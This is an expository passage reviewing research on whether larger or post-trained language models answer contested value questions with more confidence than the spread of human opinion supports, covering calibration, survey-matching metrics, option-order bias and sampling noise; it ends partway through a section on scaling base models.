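# Does scale make language models more confident about contested values?

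## What would it mean for a model to be too confident about a contested value?

People ask assistants built on large language models, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, whether abortion is wrong, how much a grown child owes an ageing parent, and whether to report a friend who cheated in an exam. Many of these are contested value questions, meaning questions about what is right, good or preferable on which a surveyed population is substantially divided. The share of that population choosing each answer is the human distribution. A model could be too confident, answering such a question with more certainty than the division among people supports. Making models larger and training them more might reduce this problem or make it worse.

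### Three kinds of confidence

Suppose 55 of every 100 people in a country agree that adult children have a duty to provide long-term care for their parents, and 45 disagree. A researcher asks a model whether it agrees 100 times, each time in a fresh conversation, and it answers "agree" 97 times. The researcher then asks how the people of that country would answer, and the model writes "60% agree, 40% disagree". Finally, the researcher poses as someone with an ailing father and asks for advice. The reply begins, "Families see this differently, and there may be no single right answer."

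The figures are invented, but each of these results could be taken as the model's confidence. The answer distribution is how often the model itself gives each answer, here 97 to 3. The estimated distribution is the set of percentages it gives when asked how a population would answer, here 60 to 40. Stated confidence is how certain an answer sounds to the reader, either from its wording or from a reported number such as "I am 90% sure". In the example, the model's answers are far more one-sided than the public's and its estimate is nearly right, but its wording is cautious, so anyone who saw only the advice would not think the model overconfident.

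Real models show a similar gap between answers and estimates. In *Speak vs. Know*, Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026) measured both on questions from the World Values Survey, which covers dozens of countries. They measured spread by entropy, which is zero when all answers agree and highest when every option is equally common. People's answers had an average entropy of 0.766. Three post-trained models wrote estimates that were slightly more spread out, at 0.83 to 0.87, but the models' own answer distributions were less spread out, at 0.17 to 0.51. When the prompt named no country, a model's most likely answer matched the option with the highest percentage in its estimate on only 56% to 68% of the questions.

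### Where the answers come from

A model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a score for every token it knows and turns the scores into probabilities, which the software uses to pick the next token. If a question has lettered options, researchers can read the answer distribution from the probabilities of "A", "B" and so on at the point where the answer begins. For sentence-length answers, they can collect many replies and group them by meaning. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) did this with 50 replies per question, counting "Paris" and "It's Paris" as the same answer.

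The model's answer also depends on a setting called the sampling temperature, T. The software divides each score z by T before converting the scores to probabilities, so option i gets the probability exp(z_i/T) / Σ_j exp(z_j/T). At T = 1 the model's probabilities are unchanged. Two options at 90% and 10% move to about 71% and 29% at T = 2.5, and to about 99% and 1% at T = 0.5, but their order never changes. At a temperature of zero the software always takes the top option, so a model with two options at 51% and 49% would give the same answer 100 times out of 100. The number of times a model repeats an answer is therefore little evidence of its confidence unless the temperature is known.

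Developers usually build an assistant in two stages. They first train a base model only to predict text, then turn it into an assistant through post-training on instructions, human preferences and rewards. The public nearly always talks to a post-trained model. Post-training can narrow the answer distribution a good deal. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) found in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* that text-davinci-003, a post-trained OpenAI model, tended to put most of its probability on a single option in opinion polls where human respondents gave varied answers.

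### Calibration when there is an answer key

Most evidence about models' confidence comes from questions that have a right answer. The usual test is calibration, the agreement between stated or implied probabilities and observed frequencies. If a model gives 100 answers at 80% confidence, about 80 should be right. If only 60 are right, the model is overconfident by 20 points. A common summary, the expected calibration error, groups answers by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and the share of right answers in each group, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size. If the model also gives 100 answers at 60% confidence and 60 are right, the error over all 200 is 10 points. A low error does not make the confidence useful, however. A model that is right 79% of the time and attaches 79% confidence to every answer has an error of zero, but its confidence does not help separate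 its right answers from its wrong ones.

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) tested Anthropic base models of four sizes, from 800 million to 52 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Calibration on a broad collection of multiple-choice questions improved with size. This result depended on the format: the model had to see lettered options, and replacing one of them with "none of the above" made calibration clearly worse. Post-trained versions of the same models looked badly overconfident, which did not surprise the researchers, since training for reward pushes a model towards whatever earns the most reward. Raising the temperature to 2.5 largely corrected the problem on three tests. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) described the same contrast. The base model's probabilities on exam questions generally matched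 its chance of being right, and post-training reduced the match.

Nakkiran and colleagues offer an explanation. Training a model to predict text penalises it for misplaced probability. If a base model's 70% answers were right only 60% of the time, shifting some probability away from them would lower the penalty, and training should make such a simple correction. Reward-based training does not push models towards calibration in this way. In their experiments, nearly all base models that answered directly were well calibrated, including those under a billion parameters. This fits poorly with the size trend in Kadavath and colleagues' results. Perhaps small models handle short free answers better than lettered options, but neither study tests this.

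Newer comparisons also find worse calibration after post-training. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared six open models in their base and post-trained forms. Post-training, together with the chat format people normally use, raised accuracy by nearly 5 points on average and calibration error by about 16. *SupportCal* (Luo, Lin and colleagues, 2026) found that base models were generally better calibrated than their post-trained counterparts on medical entrance-exam questions.

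Models' stated confidence also tends to be high. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on tasks ranging from science trivia to law-school logic puzzles. The models reported 88% confidence on average and were right 79% of the time. Their confidence varied less than the difficulty of the tasks, a pattern also seen in human judgment. When guessing a person's age at death to within one year, the models stated 34% confidence, but their chance of being right was under 10%. For guesses within twenty years, they stated about 80%, and their chance of being right was 92%.

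The gap between confidence and accuracy is wider on very hard tasks. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose open conjectures in geometry that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of solving. On the 87 that remained after an audit, its average forecast was 61.7%, but it solved only nine, or 10.3%. Choosing only problems with high forecasts favours overestimates, so the gap may be wider than it would be on problems picked by someone else. The forecasts were still informative, since a solved problem had a higher forecast than an unsolved one about 71% of the time. But in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), which tested whether models can tell an author's age from a text, stated confidence had no useful relation to correctness in five of six frontier models. Confidence differed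 reliably between models, so it was a better guide to which model was answering than to whether the answer was right.

### What counts as scale

Claims that "bigger" models are better or worse calibrated often confuse scale with release date or answer-time computation. Scale properly means a model's parameter count or its training compute, the total arithmetic used to train it. Release date doesn't determine scale, since a new model can be small. Answer-time computation is the work a model does on a question before it commits to an answer, such as writing out its reasoning.

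Kadavath and colleagues trained all four of their models on the same amount of text, so parameters and compute rose together and little else changed. Few later comparisons isolate scale so well. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) reports that when GPT-4 gave its answers a probability of about 96%, 93% of them were right, compared with 55% for GPT-3.5 at similar confidence. The paper suggests that calibration may improve with scale, but these were successive products, and more than size could have changed between them. Michael and colleagues contrast "larger reasoning models" such as DeepSeek-R1 with "smaller siblings" such as DeepSeek-V3, but DeepSeek built both on the same base model. The number of parameters therefore can't explain why R1 had a calibration error of 3 points on the age-at-death test and V3 had an error of 12.

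ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, come closer to pulling the factors apart. They scored 15 models by the average squared gap between stated probability and outcome, where lower is better and an honest random guesser gets 0.1875. The same GPT-5 model scored 0.141 at low reasoning effort, 0.117 at the standard setting and 0.121 at high, so extra answer-time computation helped up to a point. Within each generation the larger model did better. Newer was no guarantee: Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, among the most recent Google models in the test, scored 0.367, the worst of all. Even here "larger" mostly rests on product tiers, because developers seldom publish sizes. Nakkiran and colleagues met the same obstacle and used accuracy as a stand-in for scale.

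Once a model has named option C in its written reasoning, the letter C becomes much more probable as the next token, regardless of any doubts it expressed earlier. Token probabilities measured at that point are therefore a poor guide to how uncertain the model was before it began reasoning.

Larger models can be better calibrated without being more cautious. Shen (2026), in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, tested eleven post-trained models from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on science questions and common misconceptions. Median stated confidence was between 80% and 100% at every size. Calibration improved because accuracy rose toward stated confidence, which hardly changed. In the Qwen2.5 family, accuracy on the science questions rose from 34% in the smallest model to 92% in the largest, and calibration error fell from about 50 points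 to 2.

### Questions without an answer key

Calibration compares a model's confidence with the share of its answers that are right, but contested value questions, such as whether people have a duty to care for their parents, have no agreed right answers. A survey can check a model's estimated distribution of a country's answers, but it can't show whether the model's own answers are right or its wording is too certain.

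Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022) argue in *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* that measuring calibration against the majority's answer is unsound wherever people inherently disagree. Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026) demonstrate the problem in *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*. They built an artificial task in which the labels for one group of items split 70 to 30, then adjusted a classifier's temperature to fit the majority label, as is standard. Calibration error fell from 3.25% to 1.11% when measured against the majority label, but rose from 6.26% to 9.64% when measured against labels drawn from the actual split. The adjustment had made the classifier more confident in an answer that 30% of labellers would reject. Similarly, a model that put 100% on "agree" in the parental-care example would score perfectly against the majority answer, even though only 55%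 of people agreed.

Tao and colleagues propose using the split itself as the target. Applied to values, this means a model is too confident when its answers are more concentrated than people's. This definition has to specify which people, since a country, a religious community and the whole world may divide quite differently.

The other candidate is a justified degree of belief, meaning how sure a careful reasoner would be given the arguments, the relevant facts and the knowledge that others disagree. This can be higher or lower than the level of public agreement suggests. A public may split evenly over a policy because half of it is mistaken about the policy's effects, and someone who knew the effects could reasonably favor one side strongly. People can also agree almost unanimously on the basis of weak arguments.

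In the parental-care example, 97 answers of "agree" are plainly too many if the target is 55. If the standard is justified belief, the count is much weaker evidence of overconfidence. A voter who prefers one candidate by 60 to 40 still votes for that candidate every time. Similarly, a model that always gives the answer it rates slightly higher would answer as uniformly as a model that gives the other side no weight. Distinguishing the two would require checking their stated confidence and assuming it is accurate.

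## How is a model's confidence compared with the spread of human views?

Researchers who use the distribution of human answers as their target choose a survey, calculate the share of people who gave each answer, obtain a model's share for each answer, and compute the distance between the two distributions. Their choices at each step can change whether the model looks overconfident.

In an invented example, 55% of people answer "agree" to the parental-care question and 45% answer "disagree", while 95% agree that it is wrong to steal a neighbour's bicycle and 5% disagree. Model A answers "agree" 98% of the time on both questions, and model B splits 50/50 on both. Model A is therefore close to the human split on theft but far too confident on parental care, while model B is close on parental care but far too uncertain on theft.

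### Building the human distribution

Opinion surveys suit this comparison because many people choose from the same fixed options, and a researcher can put the same question to a model almost unchanged. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* introduced OpinionQA, a dataset of 1,498 multiple-choice questions from 15 polls in the Pew Research Center's American Trends Panel. The topics range from abortion to automation. The dataset shows how answers were distributed among the US public and within 60 groups, such as Democrats and people aged 65 or over.

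The people who answer a poll rarely match the population, so survey organisations weight the answers. Suppose a poll on parental care reaches 800 people over 50 and 200 younger people, in a country where the two groups are equally large. If 60% of the older group and 50% of the younger group agree, a raw count gives 58% agreement. Giving each younger person four times the weight of an older one changes the figure to 55%. In OpinionQA, an option's share is the total weight of the people who chose it, with all weights adding up to 1.

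GlobalOpinionQA extends the approach to other countries. In *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) took 2,203 questions from Pew's Global Attitudes surveys and 353 from the World Values Survey. For each country, they divided the number of people who chose an option by the number who answered the question, so every respondent counted equally. One question was whether a good democracy or a strong economy is more important. In the United States, 41% of people chose the economy, compared with 49% in Turkey and 83% in Russia, but the Anthropic assistant tested in the paper gave it a probability of only 1.35%. The model was more one-sided than any of these publics, and about twice as far from the Russian public as from the American one.

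Some people answer "don't know" or decline to answer, and researchers have to decide how to handle these responses. If 49.5% agree, 40.5% disagree and 10% don't know, dropping the last group gives 55% agreement and 45% disagreement. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* leaves refusals out of the main comparison and separately compares the refusal rates of people and models.

The survey's design also affects the result. *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality* (2026) describes a well-known case from US polling. Bill Clinton's rating was 50% when respondents were asked about him first and 57% when they were asked about Al Gore first. Gore's was 68% when he came first and 60% when he came second. A gap of a few points between a model and a survey therefore means little, since a different question order could have changed the survey result by as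 much.

### Obtaining the model's distribution

The most common method is to read the probabilities a model assigns to the option letters, ignore all other tokens, and rescale the letters' probabilities to add up to 1. This takes a single query and gives the model's answer distribution when it has to reply with one letter.

Rescaling can hide how often a model would decline to answer. Suppose an assistant gives 90% of its probability to words that begin a refusal, 9.8% to the letter for "agree" and 0.2% to the letter for "disagree". After rescaling, it looks exactly like model A, although it would nearly always decline to answer. Base models seem less prone to this problem. Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025) found in *SIMBENCH*, a benchmark of how well models predict groups' answers, that even a base model with half a billion parameters put up to 98% of its probability on the listed options.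 Assistants also often begin with a phrase such as "My answer is", so the first token may reveal little about the answer that follows. In *Survey Response Generation*, Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues (2025) tried supplying that phrase themselves and reading the probabilities after it.

Confidence is also hard to measure because many hosted models return probabilities for only the most likely tokens, or for none. Liu and colleagues used the top 20. They also found that DeepSeek-V4-Flash returned all its probability on one option at a temperature of zero, which would have looked like complete certainty on every question, so they queried it at a temperature of 1 to recover the spread.

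Even accurate token probabilities may be misleading. Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024), in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, told models the bias of a coin and asked them to simulate a flip. The probabilities of "heads" and "tails" were often far from the stated bias, though the models came much closer when they wrote down the percentages or produced a run of 30 flips. The token probabilities still describe the model's behavior, since a user who asked for one flip at a time would get results that follow them, but they are poor evidence of what information the model has about the coin. *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality* makes the related point that researchers who treat these probabilities as a population's survey responses need to defend that assumption.

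Another method, repeated sampling, works even for hosted models that return only text. Its main drawbacks are expense and noise. *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026) uses ten samples at a temperature of 1 for models that don't reveal token probabilities. Ten samples from model A would all be "agree" about 82% of the time, so it would usually look the same as a model that never disagrees. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (2026) recommends at least 100 samples. It also warns against always taking the model's most probable answer, which can understate how well the model matches people.

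Letting the model reason before it answers has also had mixed results. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* found that combining written reasoning with sampling gave the closest match to the World Values Survey. Ahnert and colleagues found no consistent gain from reasoning on political attitudes in the United States and Germany. In *Beyond Averages*, Moon, Kim and colleagues (2026) found that prompting for reasoning made the match worse in a Korean study of instant-noodle purchases.

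The remaining method is to ask the model for percentages. Hu and colleagues told each model that it was a group of people with certain characteristics and asked what percentage of the group would choose each option, in whole numbers adding up to 100. They rescaled any answers that did not add up. One reply gives a full set of shares, including small ones that sampling would miss. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026) tested this with air travel from Indianapolis. Llama-3.3-70B gave only two different answers when asked 300 times to name one destination, but listed about 35 destinations when asked once for a distribution.

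Asking a model to write percentages usually gives the closest match to human data. Ahnert and colleagues found this for the distribution of answers within subgroups when they compared eight methods over 32 million simulated answers. But the percentages are the model's estimate of a distribution, so a close match is no evidence that its own answers are suitably spread out.

Hu and colleagues read token probabilities from base models but asked post-trained models for percentages, because each kind of model did better with the method used for it. This is reasonable for testing how well each kind can predict people's responses. But any difference between a base model and its post-trained version then combines the effect of post-training with the effect of changing the measurement.

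### The order of the options

Models often favour an option because of its letter or its place in the list. Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, gave 25 questions from a US census survey to 43 models, with the options in many different orders. A model with no such preference should choose each letter equally often across these orders, so they measured the bias as the average probability of "A" minus 1/k, where k is the number of options. All 43 models had a substantial bias towards "A", especially those with a few billion parameters or fewer. If a study keeps the options in one order, a change in letter bias could therefore look like an effect of scale on opinions.

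The effect can be as large as real differences of opinion. In *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026), reversing the response scale moved a small model's average answer by about 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1. Ahnert and colleagues compared answers across four versions of each question, with lettered or full-text options in the original or reversed order. They measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is the level expected by chance. For models of 32 to 70 billion parameters, agreement was 0.27 with first-token probabilities, 0.60 with written percentages and 0.74 when the model had to choose one valid option. For the smallest models, agreement was only 0.07 with written percentages.

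Researchers disagree about whether models favor certain options because of their letters or their positions. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, reviews evidence that the letters matter more. In one experiment, removing them reduced GPT-3.5's variability between options from 5.5 to 1.0 on a standard measure. Other researchers have found a preference for the last option. In either case, the practical remedy for hosted models that return only text is to ask the question with the options in different orders and average the results.

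Averaging removes the order bias from the total, but it can make a model look more balanced than it is. Suppose a model picks option "A" 98% of the time regardless of the question. With "agree" listed first, it answers "agree" 98% of the time and looks like model A. With "disagree" listed first, it answers "agree" only 2% of the time. The average is 50/50, so the model looks like model B, although it never gave a balanced answer and its choices had nothing to do with parental care. Reporting the results for each order alongside the average would reveal this.

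### Measures of spread and distance

Normalised entropy is −Σ p_i log p_i / log k, where p_1 to p_k are the shares over k options. It ranges from 0 to 1 whatever the number of options. People's entropy is 0.99 on parental care and 0.29 on theft. On both questions, model A's entropy is 0.14 and model B's is 1.

Comparing entropies shows whether a model's answers are too concentrated or too spread out, but not which option it favours. A model that answered "disagree" to the theft question 95% of the time would have exactly the human entropy while favouring the opposite option from most people. Averaging entropy across questions can also mislead. A model that answered 95/5 on parental care and 55/45 on theft would match people's average entropy but be 40 points off on each question.

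Total variation distance compares the shares option by option. It is half the sum of the absolute differences:

TVD(P,Q) = ½ Σ_i |p_i − q_i|

P is the human distribution and Q is the model's. On parental care, model A puts 43 percentage points more on "agree" than people do and 43 points less on "disagree", so the distance is half of 0.43 + 0.43, or 0.43. Its distance on theft is 0.03. Model B's distances are 0.05 on parental care and 0.45 on theft. Each distance is the share of the model's answers that would have to change for Q to match P.

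A real case closely resembles model A's error on parental care. In *RADIUS*, Łajewska, Davidson and colleagues (2026) used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to simulate 1,000 survey respondents, with personas based on shopping records. On a question about sexual relations between two adults of the same sex, 55% of the 2,125 people surveyed chose the most popular answer, compared with 998 of the 1,000 simulated respondents. The total variation distance between the two sets of answers was 0.45. A rank-based measure would have missed this difference in spread, because both groups had the same top answer and nearly the same order for the rest.

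The distance can also be small when the rankings differ. On another of their questions, people preferred the first statement by 53% to 46%, while the simulated respondents preferred the second by 54% to 45%. The distance was only 0.08. This would be a serious error when predicting which side has the majority, but a small one when judging whether the model reflects the division.

Total variation distance ignores how far apart the options are, which is a weakness when they form a scale. Suppose everyone answers "a great deal" on a four-point scale ending in "not at all". A model that always answers "a fair amount" and a model that always answers "not at all" both have a distance of 1. The Wasserstein distance reflects how far answers would have to move along the scale to make the two distributions match. To calculate it, researchers add up each distribution's shares from one end of the scale,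 take the absolute difference between the running totals at each step, and sum those differences. The model that answers "a fair amount" then has a distance of 1 and the other has a distance of 3. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* divides this distance by the largest possible one and subtracts the result from 1, which gives alignment scores of 0.67 and 0. With only two options, the Wasserstein and total variation distances are the same.

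The Wasserstein distance can also understate overconfidence, as Liu and colleagues point out, because a model that always gives one answer often chooses a point near the middle of human opinion. If people split 10/40/40/10 over four ordered options and a model always picks the second, its alignment score is still fairly high at 0.77, but its total variation distance is 0.60. Total variation is therefore more useful for detecting overconfidence.

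Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence with the human distribution first, KL(P‖Q) = Σ_i p_i log₂(p_i/q_i), heavily penalises a model for giving almost no probability to an answer that many people choose. Model A scores 1.56 on parental care and 0.02 on theft, for an average of 0.79. Model B scores 0.01 and 0.71, for an average of 0.36, so it is closer to the human answers by this measure. With the model's distribution first, the averages are 0.37 for A and 0.60 for B, so model A is closer. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues put the model's distribution first, while Tao and colleagues put the human distribution first.

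KL with the human distribution first also becomes infinite if the model gives zero probability to an answer that anyone chose, which happens easily when a researcher has only ten samples of the model's answers. Jensen–Shannon divergence avoids this by comparing each distribution with the average of the two. Durmus and colleagues used a similarity score based on it. Hu and colleagues preferred total variation because it is easier to interpret, and found that the two measures correlated at 0.92 across the models they checked. But in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, a squared-difference measure and KL correlated at only 0.276 for one Llama 3 model.

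All of these measures improve on comparing average answers. Moon and colleagues found that models could match the average number of noodle packs people bought, yet match the distribution less closely than a baseline that ignored the experimental conditions and repeated the pooled human answers. But measures that take one question at a time miss how answers are related, such as whether people who favour one policy tend to favour another. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* reports that models could score well on separate questions while giving sets of answers that were too typical and too uniform.

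### What an average score hides

A distance of 0.23 is hard to judge without knowing how well an uninformed guess would do. Hu and colleagues therefore compare each model with the uniform distribution U, which gives every option the same share. Their SimBench score for a question is:

S = 100 × (1 − TVD(P,Q) / mean TVD(P,U))

The mean in the denominator covers all the questions in the dataset. A perfect match scores 100. A model that always gives the uniform distribution averages 0 over the dataset, and a model that does worse averages below 0.

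In the worked example, the uniform distribution is 0.05 away from human views on parental care and 0.45 away on theft, so the mean distance is 0.25.

| Model | Measure | Parental care (people 55/45) | Theft (people 95/5) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (98/2) | Total variation distance | 0.43 | 0.03 | 0.23 |
| B (50/50) | Total variation distance | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| A (98/2) | SimBench score | −72 | 88 | 8 |
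| B (50/50) | SimBench score | 80 | −80 | 0 |

Model A is badly wrong where people are divided and model B where they agree, although their averages are similar, with A's slightly better. Readers need the parental-care column to tell whether a model is overconfident about contested values, because the average doesn't show this.

Hu and colleagues use the dataset's mean as the denominator because a separate denominator for each question would leave the score undefined wherever people split exactly evenly. Separate denominators would also give model A a score of −760 on parental care, where the uniform guess is so close to people's answers that any error is greatly magnified. Model A's average would fall from 8 to −333.

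The average also depends on the mix of questions. With nine questions like the one on theft and one like the one on parental care, model A would score 83. With the numbers reversed, it would score −333, although its answers to each kind of question are the same. Model B would score 0 in both cases. Two benchmarks could therefore give opposite results for the same model only because one contains more contested questions.

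Grouping questions by the entropy of the human answers and reporting a result for each group can show patterns that an overall score hides. Hu and colleagues did this and found that post-training helped on questions where people largely agreed and hurt on those where people were most divided.

### Flat opinions are easy to match

Even with the results split, a model can score well without any information about what people think. Model B gives 50/50 to everything but scores 80 on parental care, because a 50/50 guess always does well where opinion is nearly even.

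Liu and colleagues ranked 66 countries and regions in the World Values Survey by how close each one's answers were to percentages that OLMo-3.1-32B-Instruct, an open post-trained model, had written. Mongolia came second, with an alignment score of 0.888 against 0.892 for the United States, even though the model had seen almost no Mongolian text. The prompt named no country, so the model's percentages were the same for all 66, and the ranking could only show which populations happened to be closest to them.

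Mongolia did well because its people's answers are spread almost evenly across the options. A guess that gives every option the same share would score 0.863 with Mongolia but only 0.800 with the United States. The model improved on that guess by 0.025 for Mongolia and 0.092 for the United States, or about 18% and 46% of the gap to a perfect score. Liu and colleagues do not rule out a real similarity between the model's opinions and Mongolian ones, but the raw score is little evidence for it. When they mixed the written percentages with the model's token probabilities, Mongolia fell to tenth.

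Mongolia is part of a wider pattern. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that models generally appeared to best represent the groups whose answers were most evenly spread. They first saw this in census questions on topics such as health insurance and employment, then found it again in the surveys behind OpinionQA and GlobalOpinionQA. Earlier work had reported that models represented people over 65 and widowed people poorly. In the American data, these were also the age and marital-status groups whose answers were furthest from uniform. The models' training might still favour some groups, but researchers can't establish this from differences in alignment scores without accounting for how evenly each group's answers are spread.

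A flat guess, which gives every option the same probability, can be hard to beat. On the questions that Meister and colleagues used, many of which they chose because groups disagree about them, its average total variation distance from people's answers was 0.363. A hypothetical model that always gave the most popular answer would do much worse, with a distance of about 0.71, because it would put all its probability on one option.

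A benchmark can guard against this by including questions on which people agree, such as the theft question that exposes model B. A model with real information about opinion should give more concentrated answers when people agree and more even ones when they disagree, so researchers can check whether the entropy of the model's answers rises and falls with the entropy of people's answers.

### Noise in small samples

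The human distribution is an estimate, and it can be a poor one when there are few respondents. Suppose a population is evenly split on a question and a researcher asks ten people at random. Only about a quarter of such samples will split five to five. The number who agree will differ from five by an average of 5 × 252/1024, or about 1.23 people. The larger side therefore averages about 6.23 people, or 62% of the sample, even though the population is evenly split. With 100 people the average would be about 54%, and with 300 about 52%.

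This noise increases the measured distance more for a well-matched model than for an overconfident one. Model B matches the evenly split population, but its average distance from samples of ten would be 0.12. Model A's average distance would stay at about its true value of 0.48, because samples that lean towards "agree" offset those that lean towards "disagree". The measured gap between the two models would therefore be 0.36 instead of 0.48, so small samples understate how much worse the overconfident model matches the population.

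Benchmarks differ in how many people they require. Hu and colleagues set a minimum of 300 people per group for OpinionQA and the other large surveys, and 100 for their moral-dilemma data. The minimum was ten for two of their 20 datasets, including one on the safety of chatbot conversations. These differences make results hard to compare directly across datasets, particularly on questions that divide people.

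Measuring how well people match other people is a useful precaution. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) scores one part of a sample of 263 people against the rest and gets about 0.83 on a scale where 1 is perfect. A model with a score near 0.83 would have little room for measurable improvement. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) splits each society's respondents into halves and counts variation as real only if both halves share it. By this test, about a fifth of the apparent variation between societies was sampling noise. The simplest fix, where the data allow it, is to use more people. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) tests models on a sample of respondents but takes the human distribution from the full survey.

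Sampling noise can make it unclear which side has the majority. If 100 respondents split 55/45, the margin of error is about 10 points either way, so the lead could easily be due to chance. With 1,000 respondents, the margin is about 3 points and the lead is fairly secure. Łajewska and colleagues handle this by drawing 1,000 new samples from the survey responses and treating options as tied when their ranges across those samples overlap. A model that favours either of two tied options gets credit for matching the top choice.

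Very large samples create the opposite problem, since they make even trivial gaps statistically significant. Almost every question in their study failed a test of whether people and simulated respondents had the same distribution of answers, including the one with a distance of only 0.08. The distance is needed to judge whether a mismatch is large enough to matter, because the test can only show that it is unlikely to be due to chance.

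## Do larger base models represent the spread of opinion better?

Base models are the simplest place to look for an effect of scale, since post-training has not yet changed their answers. In theory, larger base models should come closer to the human distribution of opinion, because training pushes a model to give each possible next word the probability with which it occurs in the training text. If people disagree in that text, a good enough predictor should reproduce the disagreement.

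### What next-token training rewards

At each step of training, the model incurs a penalty equal to minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. The average penalty is the cross-entropy. Suppose "agree" follows a certain passage in a share p of cases and "disagree" follows in the rest, and the model gives "agree" the probability q. The average penalty is then:

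L(q) = −p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q)

With natural logarithms, the slope of this curve is (q − p) / (q(1 − q)). The slope is negative when q is below p and positive when q is above it, so the penalty is lowest at q = p. If the text splits 55/45, a model that gives "agree" 55% has an average penalty of 0.99 bits, and a model that gives it 98% has an average penalty of 2.56 bits. The difference, about 1.56 bits, is the KL divergence that model A scored on parental care. Cross-entropy is the entropy of the text plus the KL divergence, and training can reduce only the divergence.

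Nakkiran and colleagues use this penalty to explain why even small base models are well calibrated, and *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) makes a similar argument. Larger models could still do better by telling more questions apart. Suppose the text splits 55/45 on parental care and 95/5 on theft, and a small model can't distinguish the two questions. It does best by giving "agree" 75% on both. This model is perfectly calibrated, because "agree" follows in 75% of cases, but it is 20 points overconfident on parental care and 20 points underconfident on theft. A larger model that distinguished the questions could give 55% and 95%, which would lower the average penalty from 0.81 to 0.64 bits. Scale should therefore reduce confidence on some questions and raise it on others.

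The remaining 0.64 bits would persist at any model size, because the passage doesn't determine what the next writer thinks. Formulas for how loss falls with scale usually allow for an irreducible part like this. *Skaling* (2026) describes the widely used Chinchilla law as modeling only the reducible part, by adding a term for model size to a term for the amount of training text.

### Why web text is not a poll

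In the derivation, p is the share of passages that continue with "agree", which can be far from the share of people who agree. A poll counts each respondent once, or weights respondents to match the population. On the web, a prolific columnist contributes thousands of passages, while someone who never writes about ageing parents contributes none on that subject. Websites also copy each other's articles, and people may write more about views they hold strongly. The format matters too, because lettered options on the web probably come more often from quizzes with one right answer than from opinion polls, so a good text predictor might favour a single letter.

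Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, measured one such imbalance. They sampled documents from four English datasets used to train base models and had two language models classify them as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. Only about 5% of documents leaned either way. Among those, left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones by between 1.66 and 2.55 to 1, a share of 62% to 72%. The true share may be higher, because the classifier missed more left-leaning documents than right-leaning ones.

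They then compared the datasets with the models trained on them, using 239 policy statements from European voting-advice websites. Across eight policy issues, the base version of Olmo 3 tended to take the same positions as its training documents, with a correlation of about 0.9. The correlation was 0.88 for Falcon 2 and 0.66 for Pythia, though Pythia's could be due to chance, partly because it gave many unusable answers. Eight issues is a small sample, and a high correlation doesn't mean that the models' percentages match those in the data. But the positive correlations are what the cross-entropy argument predicts.

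*Language Models Trained on Media Diets Can Predict Public Opinion* (2023) offers more direct evidence that the choice of text matters. Models trained on particular media helped to predict the survey answers of people who used those media, even after controlling for demographics.

The mismatch between text and population limits how much scale can help. If 70% of passages express agreement but 55% of people agree, a perfect text predictor will give "agree" a probability of 70%. Its total variation distance from public opinion will be 0.15 and its KL divergence 0.07 bits, however large the model is. A prompt that describes the respondent may help if there is enough text by or about people of that kind, since the model's prediction would then be based on that text.

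### Eighty-five models on the same text

Ziems, Held and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test of scale in *Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation with LLMs?* They evaluated 85 base models with the same architecture, trained on the same English web corpus, DCLM. The models had 200 million to 12 billion parameters and used 10^18 to 10^20 arithmetic operations in training. At a given compute budget, a larger model has to train on less text, so the suite includes many combinations of model size and amount of text. The researchers fitted their trend through the best combination at each budget.

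The human distributions came from the latest wave of the World Values Survey, conducted from 2017 to 2022. Ziems and colleagues divided respondents by country or region, sex, age, education, social class, religiosity, and whether they lived in a town or the countryside. One target might be the answers of working-class, religious, millennial women with primary education in rural Bangladesh. For each group, they kept only the questions that at least 30 people had answered. The remaining groups came from 17 countries or regions, mostly in Asia and North Africa. Canada was the only one in North America, and none were in Western Europe.

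Each prompt looked like the transcript of a survey interview. It gave the person's answers to the background questions, then asked the target question with lettered options. The researchers computed the probability of each full answer (letter and text) and measured the KL divergence between people's answers and the model's.

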